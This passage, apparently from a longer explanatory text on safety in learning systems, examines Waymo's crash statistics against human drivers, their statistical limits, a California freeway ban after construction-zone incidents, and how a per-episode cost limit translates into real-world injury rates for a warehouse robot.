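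The same calculation shows where there is too little data. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and lists a 100% reduction for both. In Los Angeles its cars drove 67 million miles, so the upper bound is 3/67, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta data therefore do not yet show that the cars are safer there. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

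Some choices in the comparison favour Waymo, though not by enough to reverse the result. The human injury rate is adjusted upward to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

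An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. The results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

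None of this evidence applies to other companies' cars. Those companies report their crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, the results cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. They also pool many software versions, so the total could mask a less safe version, just as the average in the invented table masks the result for the limit of 5.

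Events on California's freeways in November 2026 show how much conditions matter. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. No one was hurt and the cars hit nothing, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the problem.

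Operating data like Waymo's also don't test adjustable safety, because they come from cars that people ride in, and no company would set some of those cars to a riskier level to measure the effect. Comparisons across safety levels have to come mainly from simulators and closed tracks, with road data as a check on the level in use.

### From a required level to a cost limit

When California's regulator banned the cars, it judged that they posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety but did not set a maximum failure rate. It will lift the ban once Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Before releasing new software, Waymo makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company sets acceptance criteria for this and uses crash data as a later check, not as proof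 that the cars are safe enough.

A cost limit of 25 cannot express either requirement. An average over episodes does not show whether a car recognises a construction zone, and someone still has to decide which risks are reasonable.

A requirement can also be a number, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a warehouse allows its robot one injury per million hours. An episode of 1,000 steps at ten steps a second lasts 100 seconds, so a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode permits 900 per hour. A robot at that limit would meet the warehouse's requirement only if each unsafe step had at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone. The simulator cannot provide this probability because it does not model injuries.

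An engineer with data from the site could work in the other direction. Suppose records show that one in 10,000 entries into the space around a worker leads to an injury. The robot could then be allowed to enter that space once per 100 hours, or once in 3,600 episodes. This is a whole-run safety of about 0.9997, which would take about 10,800 clean runs to confirm. A simulator could complete these runs in minutes, but the result would hold only if the simulated workers moved like real ones and the simulated robot entered their space as often as the real robot does.

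Confirming the final injury rate directly would require three million hours of operation without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock would need about four months, and the test would have to start again if a software update changed how the robots behave.
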